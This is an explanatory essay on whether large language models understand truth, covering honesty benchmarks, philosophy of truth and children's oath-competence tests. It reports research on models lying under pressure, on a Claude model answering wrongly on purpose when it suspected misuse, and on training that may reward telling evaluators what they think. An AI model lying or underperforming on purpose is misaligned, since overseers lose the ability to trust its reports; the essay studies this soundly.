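# Do large language models understand the concept of truth, and what behaviour would show it?

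## What does it mean to ask whether a language model understands truth?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer questions, so much of the research on models and truth has measured how often the answers are correct. Whether a model has the concept of truth, meaning any grasp of what it is for an answer to be correct, is a separate question that belongs to philosophy as much as to computer science.

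Knowing facts is different from understanding the concept of truth. Suppose a schoolchild believes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and was finished in 1925." The tower is in Paris, but it was finished in 1889. When a teacher tells her that the date is wrong, she understands the claim, knows roughly what would settle it, and sees why she should change her mind if the teacher is right. Someone without the concept of truth could not understand the correction, even if he could recite many dates.

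### How a language model works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, news article or forum thread, and predicts what comes next. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions. Nobody needs to label the documents true or false. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction nonetheless requires more than learning how text is usually phrased. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some version of the multiplication procedure. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, it needs to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

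A pre-trained model will continue any document in any voice. Developers then teach it to answer questions through post-training, in which they supply dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies are more often helpful and accurate. This produces the Assistant persona, the character that the model presents by default. Marks and colleagues compare the underlying model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They freely ascribe beliefs to the character but call it fraught to ascribe them to the model, though they are unsure how complete their picture is. The question "Does the model believe this?" can therefore be about the underlying model or about the Assistant.

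Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought consists of ordinary predicted tokens, marked off from the answer, and it may not accurately describe how the model produced that answer.

### Accuracy, honesty, belief and the concept of truth

A model's accuracy is how often its statements are true. A good railway timetable is highly accurate but has no beliefs, honesty or concepts.

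A speaker is honest when what they say matches what they believe to be true. The schoolchild who believes the answer is 1925 and writes it in her exam is honest but wrong. A tour guide who has the same false belief but answers "1889" to mislead a tourist is being dishonest, even though the answer is true. Immanuel Kant argued that a speaker controls whether an utterance is sincere but not whether it is true, a point that *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) takes from his dispute with Benjamin Constant over lying to a murderer.

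Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Suppose the question is about some quantity Y, such as the year of completion. The answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if, given what the system has observed, its own picture of the world makes no other value more probable:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations), for every alternative y′.

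The first condition refers only to the world, while the second refers to the system's own probabilities. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable and well-informed system are exactly the truthful ones. An experimenter therefore cannot distinguish honesty from truthfulness by plainly asking an easy question, and has to give the model a reason to depart from its own view.

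Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy, using 1,500 prompts that put models under some pressure to state a falsehood. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models are old by now and the trend in honesty may not have lasted, but two scores that move in opposite directions are clearly measuring different things. Ren and colleagues complain that developers have reported accuracy tests as tests of honesty.

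Belief is harder to define, but it is roughly a state that represents how things are and guides behaviour across different situations. A dog waiting at the door believes, in the everyday sense, that its owner is about to come in. The belief may be false, but the dog is being neither honest nor dishonest, because it asserts nothing. It can also behave this way without understanding that its expectation could be mistaken. Similarly, in Ren and colleagues' example, a model names Paris when asked for the capital of France and also routes a traveller to Paris when asked for directions from the south of France to the capital. The model can use this fact in both answers without having any concept of truth.

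Having the concept of truth means being able to distinguish whether a claim is true from whether it is said, believed, likely or welcome, and to use that distinction. Philosophers disagree about what else it involves. Someone can have the concept without being accurate or honest. A conspiracy theorist who is wrong about nearly everything still uses it when insisting that the official story is false. It is hard to see how anyone could have the concept without having any beliefs, although someone could have beliefs without having the concept.

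The habitual liar has the concept of truth too, and uses it in every lie. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) explain why with an account from the psychology of lying, in which a truth-teller only has to access the truth, while a liar has to access it, represent it and hold it back. They contrast both with the "bullshitter", a figure adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who speaks without regard to whether what he says is true. If asked when the Eiffel Tower was finished, the bullshitter gives whatever year comes to mind and needs no view about the date. Even if he gives the correct year, 1889, his answer is not evidence that he has the concept of truth.

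### The neutral answer as a stand-in for belief

Suppose a model says that the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1925. It may have learned the wrong date, it may have guessed, or it may believe the date is 1889 and say 1925 anyway. Only in the last case is it lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also distinguishes lying, which requires the model to know the true answer, from hallucination, which is a confident false statement that nobody asked for. Whether an output is a lie therefore depends on what the model believes, and, as Friedl and colleagues note, developers have no direct access to that. Developers need an observable substitute.

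Researchers usually take a model's belief to be its neutral answer, which is what it says when asked plainly, with no instruction or incentive to answer otherwise. Ren and colleagues asked the plain question three times, and for yes-or-no questions they added two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief on the point, so nothing it said about it under pressure could count as a lie. As a check, they removed the pressure after GPT-4o had answered and asked it whether it had told the truth. Excluding evasive replies, its reports agreed with their verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This is fair support for the verdicts, though GPT-4o was reporting on its own answers.

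A better check is whether the neutral answer predicts the model's other behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models three kinds of cases: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions will produce the higher average result. They put each case to the model in 16 ways, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a single hidden number to each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether the number inferred from one group of answers predicted the other answers.

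For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The neutral answer is therefore a good measure only for strong models, which is a reason to be careful with results from older systems. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything, but using a stand-in does not require settling that question.

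A model's answers are evidence of its beliefs only if the question is neutral, and it is not always obvious whether a question is. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user meant to misuse the answer. An experimenter who took those answers as the model's beliefs would have concluded that it didn't know the correct ones, when it may have known them.

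The neutral answer can also vary with the reasoning that precedes it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the replies came from which stretch of reasoning the model had written. A neutral answer taken before any reasoning may therefore not be the right baseline for a lie told after a page of reasoning.

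A deeper weakness is that the method assumes a model will answer honestly when asked plainly. A model that told the same falsehood every time, with or without pressure, would look sincerely mistaken, and repeating the question would not reveal the deception. The answers also come from the Assistant, so on Marks and colleagues' account, the neutral answer is primarily evidence about what that character believes.

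### Three tests on one sentence

Suppose a model, when asked neutrally, says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and dates from 1889. An experimenter can then ask more of the model than the right date.

A user can tell the model to lie about the year the tower was finished. Any wrong year passes this test, so a model that picked a year at random would almost certainly pass. Yes-or-no questions are stricter, because a model that guesses whether the tower was finished before 1900 gives the false answer only half the time. To give the false answer reliably over hundreds of such questions, a model needs some way to tell which answer to avoid. Even then, the test measures the ability to produce falsehoods on demand, which is lying only in a weak sense. The definition of lying that Ren and colleagues adopt requires the speaker to intend that the hearer accept the statement as true, and a user who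 has just asked for a lie won't believe it.

She can show the model the whole sentence, with 1925 in it, and ask which part is false. Answering "The sentence is false" would be correct but incomplete. A full answer identifies the date, not Paris, as the false part and adds that 1889 would make the sentence true. To give that answer, the model has to apply the distinction between true and false to parts of a claim, and treat one false part as enough to make the whole claim false.

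She can then push back by saying, "I'm fairly sure it was 1925." She has given no evidence, so the model should keep its answer and explain why. Keeping the answer doesn't by itself show that the model understands truth, since a recording would also repeat the same answer. If she produced a good source for a different date, a model with the concept should reconsider. The test is whether the model treats the two cases differently, because a good source bears on whether the answer is true and a user's displeasure only on whether it is welcome.

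Passing the test on this sentence alone would show little, because the Eiffel Tower is so famous that its date will have appeared many times in a model's training data.

### The dispute in its simplest form

One side holds that a text predictor has access only to text, not to truth, and so cannot even lie. The other holds that a system that can reliably do all three of these things must be using the distinction between true and false.

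Early on, there was good evidence for the sceptical position. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Truthful AI* that language modelling trains a system to imitate what people would write, and people write a good deal that is false. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested the models of the day on 817 questions, many of which invited a popular misconception. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. According to Ren and colleagues, even larger models have since reversed that trend. But Hargadon (2026), a commentator writing on his own blog, still argues that models weight claims by how often they appear, so a prolific liar in the training text is amplified, whereas a person would learn to discount him.

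The best-known version of the claim that ChatGPT can make false statements but cannot lie comes from a 2023 essay in The Conversation. Its argument relies on a theory of testimony and has little to do with text prediction. On this theory, a person who tells someone that it is raining takes responsibility for its being true and offers a kind of guarantee. The essay argues that ChatGPT cannot give or abuse such a guarantee because it is not a moral agent. This is an argument about assertion, which involves vouching for one's words in a way that reading a sentence aloud does not. Philosophers still disagree about whether a model can assert anything, as *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes. Even if the essay is right, it leaves open whether a model understands the concept of truth, since a being that cannot give assurances could still tell true from false.

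Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI*, a blog essay about early lie-detection research, presented the opposing view at about the same time. It opens by stating that AIs sometimes lie, and illustrates the research with paired requests, one to name the capital of France truthfully and one to answer with a lie. It also describes the model as a next-token predictor and "not really a real mind". So the two camps could agree about how the model works and still disagree about whether it lies.

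The disagreement is over the inference from "it only predicts text" to "it has no access to truth", which is weaker than it looks. The date that appears most often with the Eiffel Tower's name is presumably 1889. If a model is told to lie, the likely continuation is some other date, so a model that simply repeated the most common one would fail. To predict a liar's reply well, a model has to work out which answer to avoid. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes one way a model could learn this from unlabelled text. Truthful writers share features of style and content, and so do untruthful ones, so a model that learns to recognise the two groups can separate true statements from false ones.

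A sceptic can raise a stronger objection, that the model follows what most sources say or what its trainers would have marked correct, and that neither of those is truth. Friedl and colleagues make this objection precise by considering training that rewards answers an evaluator judges correct, where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training does not favour one equally capable system over another, it may produce either a system that reports its own best guess or one that reports what the evaluator would think. The two systems give the same answers throughout training, and they would also agree about the Eiffel Tower and every other question where the evaluator is right.

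## What would it take to have the concept of truth?

A system could answer every question correctly by reporting what its evaluator would think, without using the concept of truth. To say what such a system lacks, we need an account of the concept, and philosophers disagree about that. Paul Horwich, Michael Dummett, Donald Davidson and Huw Price each suggest a different kind of behaviour to look for. None of them was writing about language models, so the tests below are adapted from what they wrote about people.

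### Reasoning with the word "true"

Philosophers have usually looked for some property that all true claims share. On the correspondence theory, a claim is true if it matches the facts. On the coherence theory, it is true if it belongs to a system of beliefs that fit together, and on the pragmatist theory, it is true if acting on it works. In *Truth* (1998, first published in 1990), Horwich thinks there is no such property. Nobody has managed to say exactly what correspondence is. Beliefs can fit together, and fit all the evidence anyone could have, and still be false. And people who act on true beliefs sometimes fail.

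Horwich's own theory, minimalism, consists of the instances of one pattern, the equivalence schema:

The claim that p is true if and only if p.

Any declarative sentence can replace p in the schema "The claim that p is true if and only if p." For example, the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is true if and only if the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Each instance is trivial, and Horwich thinks there is nothing more to truth than these instances, though there are infinitely many of them.

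If "it is true that eels are good" comes to the same thing as "eels are good", it is not obvious why a language should have the word at all. Horwich's answer is that people often want to endorse a claim without being able to state it. In his example, someone trusts Oscar's judgement about food, and Oscar has just made a remark that the listener didn't catch. The listener can still believe that what Oscar said is true. When the listener later learns what the remark was, the schema does the rest:

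1. What Oscar said is true.
2. What Oscar said is that eels are good.
3. So the claim that eels are good is true.
4. The claim that eels are good is true if and only if eels are good.
5. So eels are good.

Generalisations work the same way. Without the word "true", someone who wanted to say "everything she said is true" would have to say that if she said snow is white, then snow is white, and if she said milk is white, then milk is white, and so on without end.

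Horwich says that to understand the word "true", a person must be inclined to accept instances of the schema, and this inclination must explain the other ways they use the word. The second condition is important for testing because a parrot could memorise a few instances, by learning to add "that's true" after "snow is white", and still be unable to do anything with "what Oscar said is true". Horwich also says that the schema covers sentences in any possible extension of English, so an experimenter can use invented words and facts, which no model can have memorised.

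To test whether a model can reason from claims about truth to claims about the world and back, an experimenter could, for example, give it a letter in which Linda makes ten claims about a town that doesn't exist, and tell it that everything in the letter is true. If the letter says that the ferry leaves at noon, the model should be ready to tell a traveller to be at the harbour by noon. The experimenter then withdraws the assurance and tells the model that the ferry in fact leaves at ten. The model should conclude that not everything in the letter is true, without concluding that the other nine claims are false.

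This test partly covers the distinction between being true and being said, believed, likely or welcome. The words after "if and only if" are about when the ferry leaves, not about Linda or what most people in the town believe. To follow the schema when Linda is sincere, popular and wrong, a model has to distinguish what she said from when the ferry actually leaves.

If p is the sentence "This claim is not true", the schema implies that the claim is true if and only if it is not true. Horwich excludes instances that lead to such paradoxes, so a model that refuses to apply the schema to them does not fail the test. He also accepts Anil Gupta's point that the schema cannot explain why Julius Caesar is not true, so he adds that only propositions, the things people state and believe, can be true.

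An obvious objection is that the test is too easy, since a few lines of code could delete "it is true that" from the front of a sentence, and a slightly longer program could carry out the inference about Oscar. Horwich answers that accepting the schema amounts to having the concept only for someone who can already grasp the claims that go into it. These programs don't grasp claims about eels, for example. Whether a language model does depends partly on how its words connect to the world, and no test of inference alone can settle that.

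### What an assertion is for

Michael Dummett's *Truth*, first published in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* for 1958–9, changed how philosophers discussed truth. Klempner (2017) explains in *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'* that philosophers at the time mostly argued over correspondence and coherence, and that Dummett saw a more illuminating approach. He asked what people do with the distinction between true and false.

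Dummett compares truth with winning a game. Suppose someone learns chess from a rulebook that gives the starting position and the permitted moves, and that sorts the final positions into three classes labelled "win", "loss" and "draw", words the learner has never come across. He could classify any final position correctly and still not know that the players are trying to win. The same rulebook would fit a game in which each player tries to be checkmated. Dummett thinks part of the concept of winning is that players try to win, and part of the concept of truth is that people who make statements aim to make true ones. The equivalence schema sorts claims into true and false, but it doesn't specify which a speaker is supposed to aim for.

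The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of "assertion aims at truth" on which it means little more than that people make assertions with declarative sentences, the kind that can be true. That reading leaves something unexplained, because people can also use a declarative sentence to reject the claim it expresses. If a speaker rejects "Snow is black", we can use the schema to infer that he also rejects "It is true that snow is black", but this doesn't help to distinguish rejecting from asserting. The problem is very similar to that of the game that people play to lose. Someone who had mastered the schema but didn't understand the difference between asserting a claim and rejecting it would be missing something basic.

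Horwich can agree with all of this and still deny that it belongs to the concept of truth. He points out that a theory of electrons doesn't imply that electrons are smaller than elephants unless it is combined with a theory of elephants. Similarly, he would combine the schema with facts about people to explain why they want to say and believe true things. In his example, Bill wants a beer and believes that if he nods, he will get one, so he nods. If his belief is true, it follows from the schema that if he nods, he will get a beer, and so he gets one. This explanation shows why Bill is better off with a true belief than with a false one, without requiring truth to be more than the schema makes it.

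The disagreement is about whether the aim of speaking truly belongs to the concept of truth or to the practice of assertion. It makes sense to run Dummett's test on a language model either way, because the definition used here requires the ability to *use* the distinction between true and false, and a speaker to whom it made no difference whether his assertions were true or false would not be using it.

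The test for having the concept of truth is whether a speaker treats falsity as a fault in an assertion. Suppose a model tells a user that the ferry leaves at noon, then reads the harbour's timetable, which lists the departure at ten. A system that could only classify statements would label the noon claim false and do nothing more. A speaker that understands what assertion is for would also withdraw the claim, warn the user who relied on it, and perhaps check other times taken from the same source.

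The experimenter has to make sure that the model is responding to falsity and not to complaints. People who say false things often get complaints, so a model that has learned to apologise after complaints will appear to treat falsity as a fault. Experimenters can separate the two by testing false claims that pleased the user and true claims that the user complained about. Fiction provides another check. If a character in a play says that the ferry leaves at noon when it leaves at ten, the playwright has nothing to withdraw, because the playwright asserted nothing. A model that corrected every false line in a play would show that it had learned to reject false sentences, but not that it knew what is wrong with a false assertion.

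Lying is no objection to Dummett's account, since a lie works only if the hearer takes it as an attempt to say something true.

### Finding out that one was wrong

Dummett's test concerns claims that a speaker has made to someone else. Davidson asks what a creature needs in order to believe anything in the first place, and concludes that it needs the concept of truth. Davidson (1975) argued for this in *Thought and Talk*, and then more fully in *Rational Animals* (1982), where the argument runs roughly as follows:

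1. Nobody can have just one belief. To believe that a cat went up an oak tree, a creature needs many other beliefs about cats and trees. Otherwise there is no reason to say that the belief is about a tree.
2. Anyone who has beliefs of this sort can be surprised. A man who believes that there is a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised.
3. Surprise is more than a change of mind. The man has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, so he comes to believe that his earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, and he could not have it without the concept of belief.
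4. A belief is a state that can be correct or incorrect. The man is right only if there is a coin in his pocket, whatever he happens to think. To have the concept of belief is therefore to have the concept of objective truth.
5. A creature can get this concept only by communicating in language. Two people who disagree must have the same subject in mind, and each must take the other to be talking about a world that they share.

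Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks and admits that step 5 has a gap. He thinks communication is enough to show that a creature has the concept of truth, but he doesn't know how to prove that nothing else would do, so he offers an analogy. Someone bolted to one spot could tell an object's direction but often not its distance. A person who can move about can take bearings from two places and work out the distance by triangulation. Davidson suggests that two creatures get the idea of how an object really is in a similar way, by both responding to it and talking to each other about it.

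If the argument works, creatures without language have no beliefs, a consequence most readers have found hard to accept. Davidson discusses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, and the dog stands barking up the oak. It is natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree. A person could believe one without believing the other, but he thinks nothing would count as the dog having one belief rather than the other. He accepts that it is sensible to explain a dog's behaviour in terms of beliefs, and that people often have no better explanation, but he denies that this makes the explanation literally true. An observer who knew nothing of engineering might explain a heat-seeking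 missile in the same way, and would be wrong. He holds that a week-old baby is not yet a rational creature either, though it will probably become one.

Few of Davidson's critics think his argument supports so strong a conclusion. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls his defence of the main premises compressed and unconvincing. Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, finds value in Davidson's point that beliefs come in networks, but not in the claim that belief requires the concept of belief. Drawing on research with children and animals, Adina Roskies argues that "concept of belief" changes meaning during his argument, so the conclusion doesn't follow, and that keeping to any one meaning makes some premise false. If having the concept only means registering that an expectation has failed, a dog may well have it, but not much follows about truth. If it means thinking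 of a belief as something that can be false, it does involve truth, but there is little reason to suppose that every believer needs it, since a dog that finds no cat in the oak can look somewhere else without thinking about its belief.

On a milder reading, Davidson's arguments show only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks.

The objections all apply to the step from having beliefs to having the concept of belief. They don't affect the later claim, which is all a test needs, that someone who is surprised in Davidson's sense, and recognises that an earlier belief was false, is using the concept of truth. We can hold, as seems right, that dogs have beliefs but no concept of truth, and still take this kind of surprise as good evidence of the concept when it occurs.

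Davidson discusses an example from Donald Weiss of what such evidence might look like without words. Weiss imagines Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who has never met another creature. Arthur heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it won't bend. He tries again more carefully, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss concludes that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson thinks Weiss's description assumes what it is supposed to prove, but he agrees that what matters is whether Arthur was surprised, because surprise would show that Arthur has beliefs and thoughts about those beliefs.

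The evidence can be much more exact with a language model, because an experimenter can ask it about its earlier answer. Suppose a model says that the town museum closes at six, then learns that it closes at five. Giving the new time shows only that the model has updated. The experimenter can tell it in one version that the museum changed its hours this morning, after the model had answered, and in another that the museum has closed at five for years. The earlier answer was true when the model gave it in the first version, but false all along in the second. A model that describes both cases as a mistake, or neither, has changed its answer without applying the contrast Davidson has in mind. Whether the model feels anything like surprise doesn't matter here, since Davidson defines surprise by what the person comes to believe and distinguishes it from being startled.

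Davidson thinks linguistic communication is enough for having the concept of truth, but by communication he means that each party interprets the other and takes the other to be talking about a shared world. Whether chatbots do this is part of the dispute, so the fact that they produce language doesn't show that they have the concept. Davidson's missile example doesn't show that they lack it, either. He says he knows better than the ignorant observer because the missile's designers had the relevant beliefs and desires, and because the missile lacks the wide range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. Language models also have designers, but their range of behaviour is very wide. Davidson expressly left open whether computers' origin is all that prevents them from being rational.

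### Disagreeing with someone else

Huw Price (2026) now sees links between his own work and Davidson's triangulation. His essay *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003) starts from people who can certainly talk, and distinguishes three standards that a speaker can fall short of. A speaker who asserts something without believing it is insincere, and one who believes it without adequate grounds is careless. A speaker who believes it on excellent grounds can still be wrong, because things are not as the speaker says. This third standard is the norm of truth, and Price asks what difference it makes.

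To find out, he imagines a community, the Mo'ans, that has the other two standards but not this one. Mo'ans say only what they believe, and they criticise each other for insincerity and for poor reasons. But when two of them disagree, neither concludes that somebody has made a mistake. If one says that the tower dates from 1889 and another says 1925, they each give their reasons and leave it there, like diners who have ordered different dishes. Price argues that in our own practice the norm of truth prevents this. It creates the "friction" of his title by making differences of opinion uncomfortable, which gives people a motive to argue, compare evidence and improve their views.

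Price also argues that the Mo'ans would be no better off with a word that obeyed the equivalence schema. They could say "That's true" to express the same opinion as the last speaker and "That's false" to express the opposite one, but they would still feel no need to resolve their disagreements. If he is right, a speaker could pass the test about Linda's letter perfectly and still lack what he thinks is most important about truth.

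There seems to be an easy reply, since the schema appears to prove that someone in any disagreement is mistaken. Kölbel sets out the reasoning in *Faultless disagreement*. Suppose A believes that p and B believes that not-p. If p, then by the schema B believes something that is not true. If not-p, A does. Either way, one of them believes something that is not true and so has made a mistake.

The words "and so" rely on a further assumption. The schema and ordinary logic show only that one of them believes something that is not true. To conclude that one of them has made a mistake, a person must also think that believing what is not true is a mistake, and the Mo'ans lack exactly this standard. They could follow Kölbel's reasoning up to the last step and see nothing to worry about. This is very close to Dummett's requirement that falsity count as a fault in an assertion. Price adds that it must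 be a fault that other people can point out, however sincere the speaker is and whatever their reasons.

Some philosophers accept that truth has this kind of role in conversation but describe it differently. For Price, people use "true" and "false" to approve or disapprove of what others assert. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) proposes that they use the words to acknowledge or reject another speaker's authority, meaning roughly the standing of an assertion as something others may rely on. The paper also argues that this version doesn't support Price's main point against deflationary theories such as Horwich's. The dispute makes little difference to the test, because on both views someone who calls a claim false is challenging it rather than just reporting a different opinion.

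A model that understands truth should treat a factual disagreement as something to be settled. If it is given two museum guidebooks with different dates for the same vase, it should conclude, without prompting, that at least one is wrong and look for evidence that would decide between them, such as the excavation record. For comparison, the model could be told about two visitors who disagree about whether liquorice is pleasant. Most people feel much less need to settle that, and a model that demanded evidence would be wrongly applying a rule about disagreement to a matter of taste.

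A model might give in to avoid conflict when a user insists that the date is 1925, but this would end the disagreement without settling which date is correct. Price's test requires the model to look for a reason that bears on the date, and to be able to state which reason would change its answer.

### How psychologists test children

Courts have long faced a practical version of this question. Most require a witness to take an oath, which in its simplest form is a promise to tell the truth. *Assessing children's competence to take the oath* (Lyon, 1996) explains that the oath presupposes that the witness understands what telling the truth is and what the promise commits them to. Young children are sometimes the only witnesses to a crime, and they can't be expected to explain what truth is, so psychologists have developed other ways to find out what they understand.

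The standard method is an identification task, in which an interviewer might show a child a picture of an apple, say that somebody called it a banana, and ask whether that was the truth or a lie. *Young maltreated children's competence to take the oath* (Lyon and Saywitz, 1999) reports two studies involving 192 maltreated children, the group most likely to appear in court. Many had serious delays in vocabulary, but most of the five-year-olds identified true statements and lies correctly, and knew that lying was bad and would make adults angry. However, most children up to the age of seven could not define "truth" and "lie" or explain the difference between them.

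The four-year-olds in the same research did better than chance at recognising that lying is wrong, but tended to call all the statements true. A child who does this scores 100% on the true statements and 0% on the false ones, or 50% overall if there are equally many of each. An experimenter who looked only at the true statements would see a perfect score, so experimenters need to check the answers to false statements too, including when they test language models.

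Saywitz's *Sensitively Assessing Children's Testimonial Competence* describes a project of six studies with 475 children aged four to seven: 352 maltreated children under Los Angeles juvenile court jurisdiction and 123 children at a university preschool. Most of the maltreated children understood by age five what lying is and that it is wrong, but how well they appeared to understand it depended on how the interviewer asked them to show it. Some of the younger witnesses may not have understood the request "promise to tell the truth", even if they understood the difference between truth and lies.

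In a later study, Lyon, Carrick and Quas (2010), in *Young children's competency to take the oath*, separated several abilities that the identification task runs together. They gave four tasks to children aged four to six:

- accepting or rejecting true and false statements;
- labelling such statements as "the truth" or "a lie";
- labelling the statements as "good" or "bad";
- labelling "truth" and "lie" themselves as "good" or "bad".

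Even the youngest children accepted and rejected statements almost without error. Labelling statements as "truth" or "lie" was harder and improved with age. Most children did better with "truth" than with "lie", possibly because children are reluctant to apply an unpleasant word to what someone has said. With simplified tasks, significant numbers of three-year-olds have also labelled statements correctly.

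These tasks match the philosophers' accounts quite closely. To reject "That's a banana", a child only has to recognise an apple and be able to say no. For Horwich, she doesn't yet grasp truth, because she is thinking about fruit. When she calls the statement "the truth" or "a lie", she applies a word to the statement itself, and when she calls it bad, she treats its falsity as a fault, as Dummett requires. The children found rejecting the statement easier than the other two tasks, which is some evidence that the tasks draw on different abilities.

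Strictly speaking, the tasks do not test the concept of lying. Someone who mistakenly calls a wax apple real says something false but does not lie. *Young Children's Understanding That Promising Guarantees Performance* (2016) describes the basic understanding, which appears shortly before the age of four, as knowing that "truth" refers to true statements and "lie" to false ones. Children can have this understanding before they consider what the speaker intended. The same paper notes that children seem to understand less when the questions concern wrongdoing.

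Some understanding of falsity may come earlier still. Mascaro and Morin (2015) studied how children aged two to five represent falsity, and argue that even two-year-olds can sometimes tell a false assertion from a true one. On their view, children under five have the idea of falsity, and something else explains why they often have trouble treating what people tell them as false. If so, Davidson was wrong to suppose that the concept requires fluent conversation. But two-year-olds do have some language, so the finding doesn't show that a creature could acquire the concept without any.

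The research on children suggests two lessons for testing language models. A child who fails one version of a task often passes another, so a single failure is poor evidence that the concept is missing. Children can also use the distinction between truth and falsity years before they can explain it, while language models are likely to show the opposite pattern. Their training text contains dictionaries, philosophy textbooks and much other writing about truth, so a model could produce a good definition whether or not it could use the distinction. A good definition is therefore almost no evidence that a model has the concept, and how the model handles particular claims is much more informative.

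### The accounts and the tests they support

The table gives, for each account, the behaviour that would count as evidence of the concept, and a similar behaviour that would not.

| Account | Evidence of the concept | Similar behaviour that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Horwich: accepting the equivalence schema | Moves between "p" and "it is true that p", and draws the right conclusions from "everything she said is true", with unfamiliar claims | Repeats familiar phrases containing "true" |
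| Dummett: truth as the aim of assertion | Withdraws a claim because it is false, even if the user liked it, but leaves false lines in fiction alone | Sorts claims correctly into two classes, or apologises after any complaint |
| Davidson: knowing that one's beliefs can be wrong | Recognises that an earlier answer was false, and distinguishes this from a change in the world | Replaces the old answer with a new one |
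| Price: disagreement shows that someone is mistaken | Looks for evidence that would settle a disagreement about a fact | Notes that opinions differ, or gives way |
| Developmental tests, such as those of Lyon and Saywitz | Labels both true and false statements correctly | Calls every statement true, or recites a definition |

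## Can models say what is false when asked to?

A child who called every true statement a lie and every false one the truth would get none right. She would score lower than the four-year-olds who called everything true, but we should be more confident that she can tell true statements from false ones, because by guessing she would get about half right. She might have swapped the meanings of the two words, or she might be teasing the interviewer.

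Tests of instructed lying rely on the same reasoning. An experimenter tells a model to answer falsely and checks whether it is right less often than it would be by guessing.

### Why being wrong too often is evidence

Suppose a suspect claims to remember nothing about a house, and a detective asks him 100 questions about it, each with two possible answers. Someone with no memory of the house would get about 50 right. If the suspect gets only 10 right, he almost certainly remembers many of the answers and is avoiding them.

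With four options, a blind guess is false 75% of the time. To see what a higher figure means, suppose that on a share *k* of the questions a model can pick out at least one false option and chooses it, and that it guesses blindly on the rest. Then:

share of false answers = *k* + 0.75 × (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0, 75% of the answers are false, and if *k* is 1, all of them are. A share reliably above 75% means that the model is using some information about which options are false.

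Giving a false answer on request takes slightly less knowledge than giving the right one. Suppose someone is asked for the capital of Australia and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Oslo and Lima. Even if they are unsure whether it is Canberra or Sydney, they can choose Oslo and know that the answer is false. If Canberra and Sydney were the only options, they would have to guess.

### Three models in the role of a liar

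Morales and colleagues gave 210 four-option questions to three openly available models: Gemma-4-e4b, Qwen-3.5-9b and GPT-OSS-120B. Some questions stated a rule and asked whether a character had broken it. Others asked about facts, such as how most people define fraud, and the rest asked what someone ought to do. Each model answered the whole set many times in the role of a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter" (someone indifferent to truth), with no memory of its earlier answers. The table shows how often each model chose a false option.

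| Role | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Liar | 96.3% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Indifferent to truth | 88.1% | 23.9% | 58.8% |
| Blind guessing, for comparison | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A blind guesser would choose a false option on about 158 of the 210 questions. Gemma, the least successful liar, averaged about 202 false answers, a score a blind guesser would reach less than once in a trillion passes. Solving the equation above for *k* gives 85% to 90%. This is probably an underestimate, since the same models got almost every question right as truth-tellers, and they may have given some of their true answers as liars because they failed to stay in the role.

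Morales and colleagues meant the indifferent role as a control. A model that played it by choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time, but all three models differed significantly from that. Gemma was right only 11.9% of the time, so it was avoiding true answers here too, much as a liar would. GPT-OSS was right 76.1% of the time, so it mostly went on choosing them. One cause may be that the prompt also told the models to think carefully, which is hard to combine with not caring about the answer.

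The control therefore doesn't show what these models do when truth plays no part in their choice. The argument from chance still holds, because the 75% baseline comes from arithmetic, not from this condition. GPT-OSS chose false options four times as often when playing a liar as in the indifferent role, so a strange role and an unusual prompt are not enough to explain its false answers.

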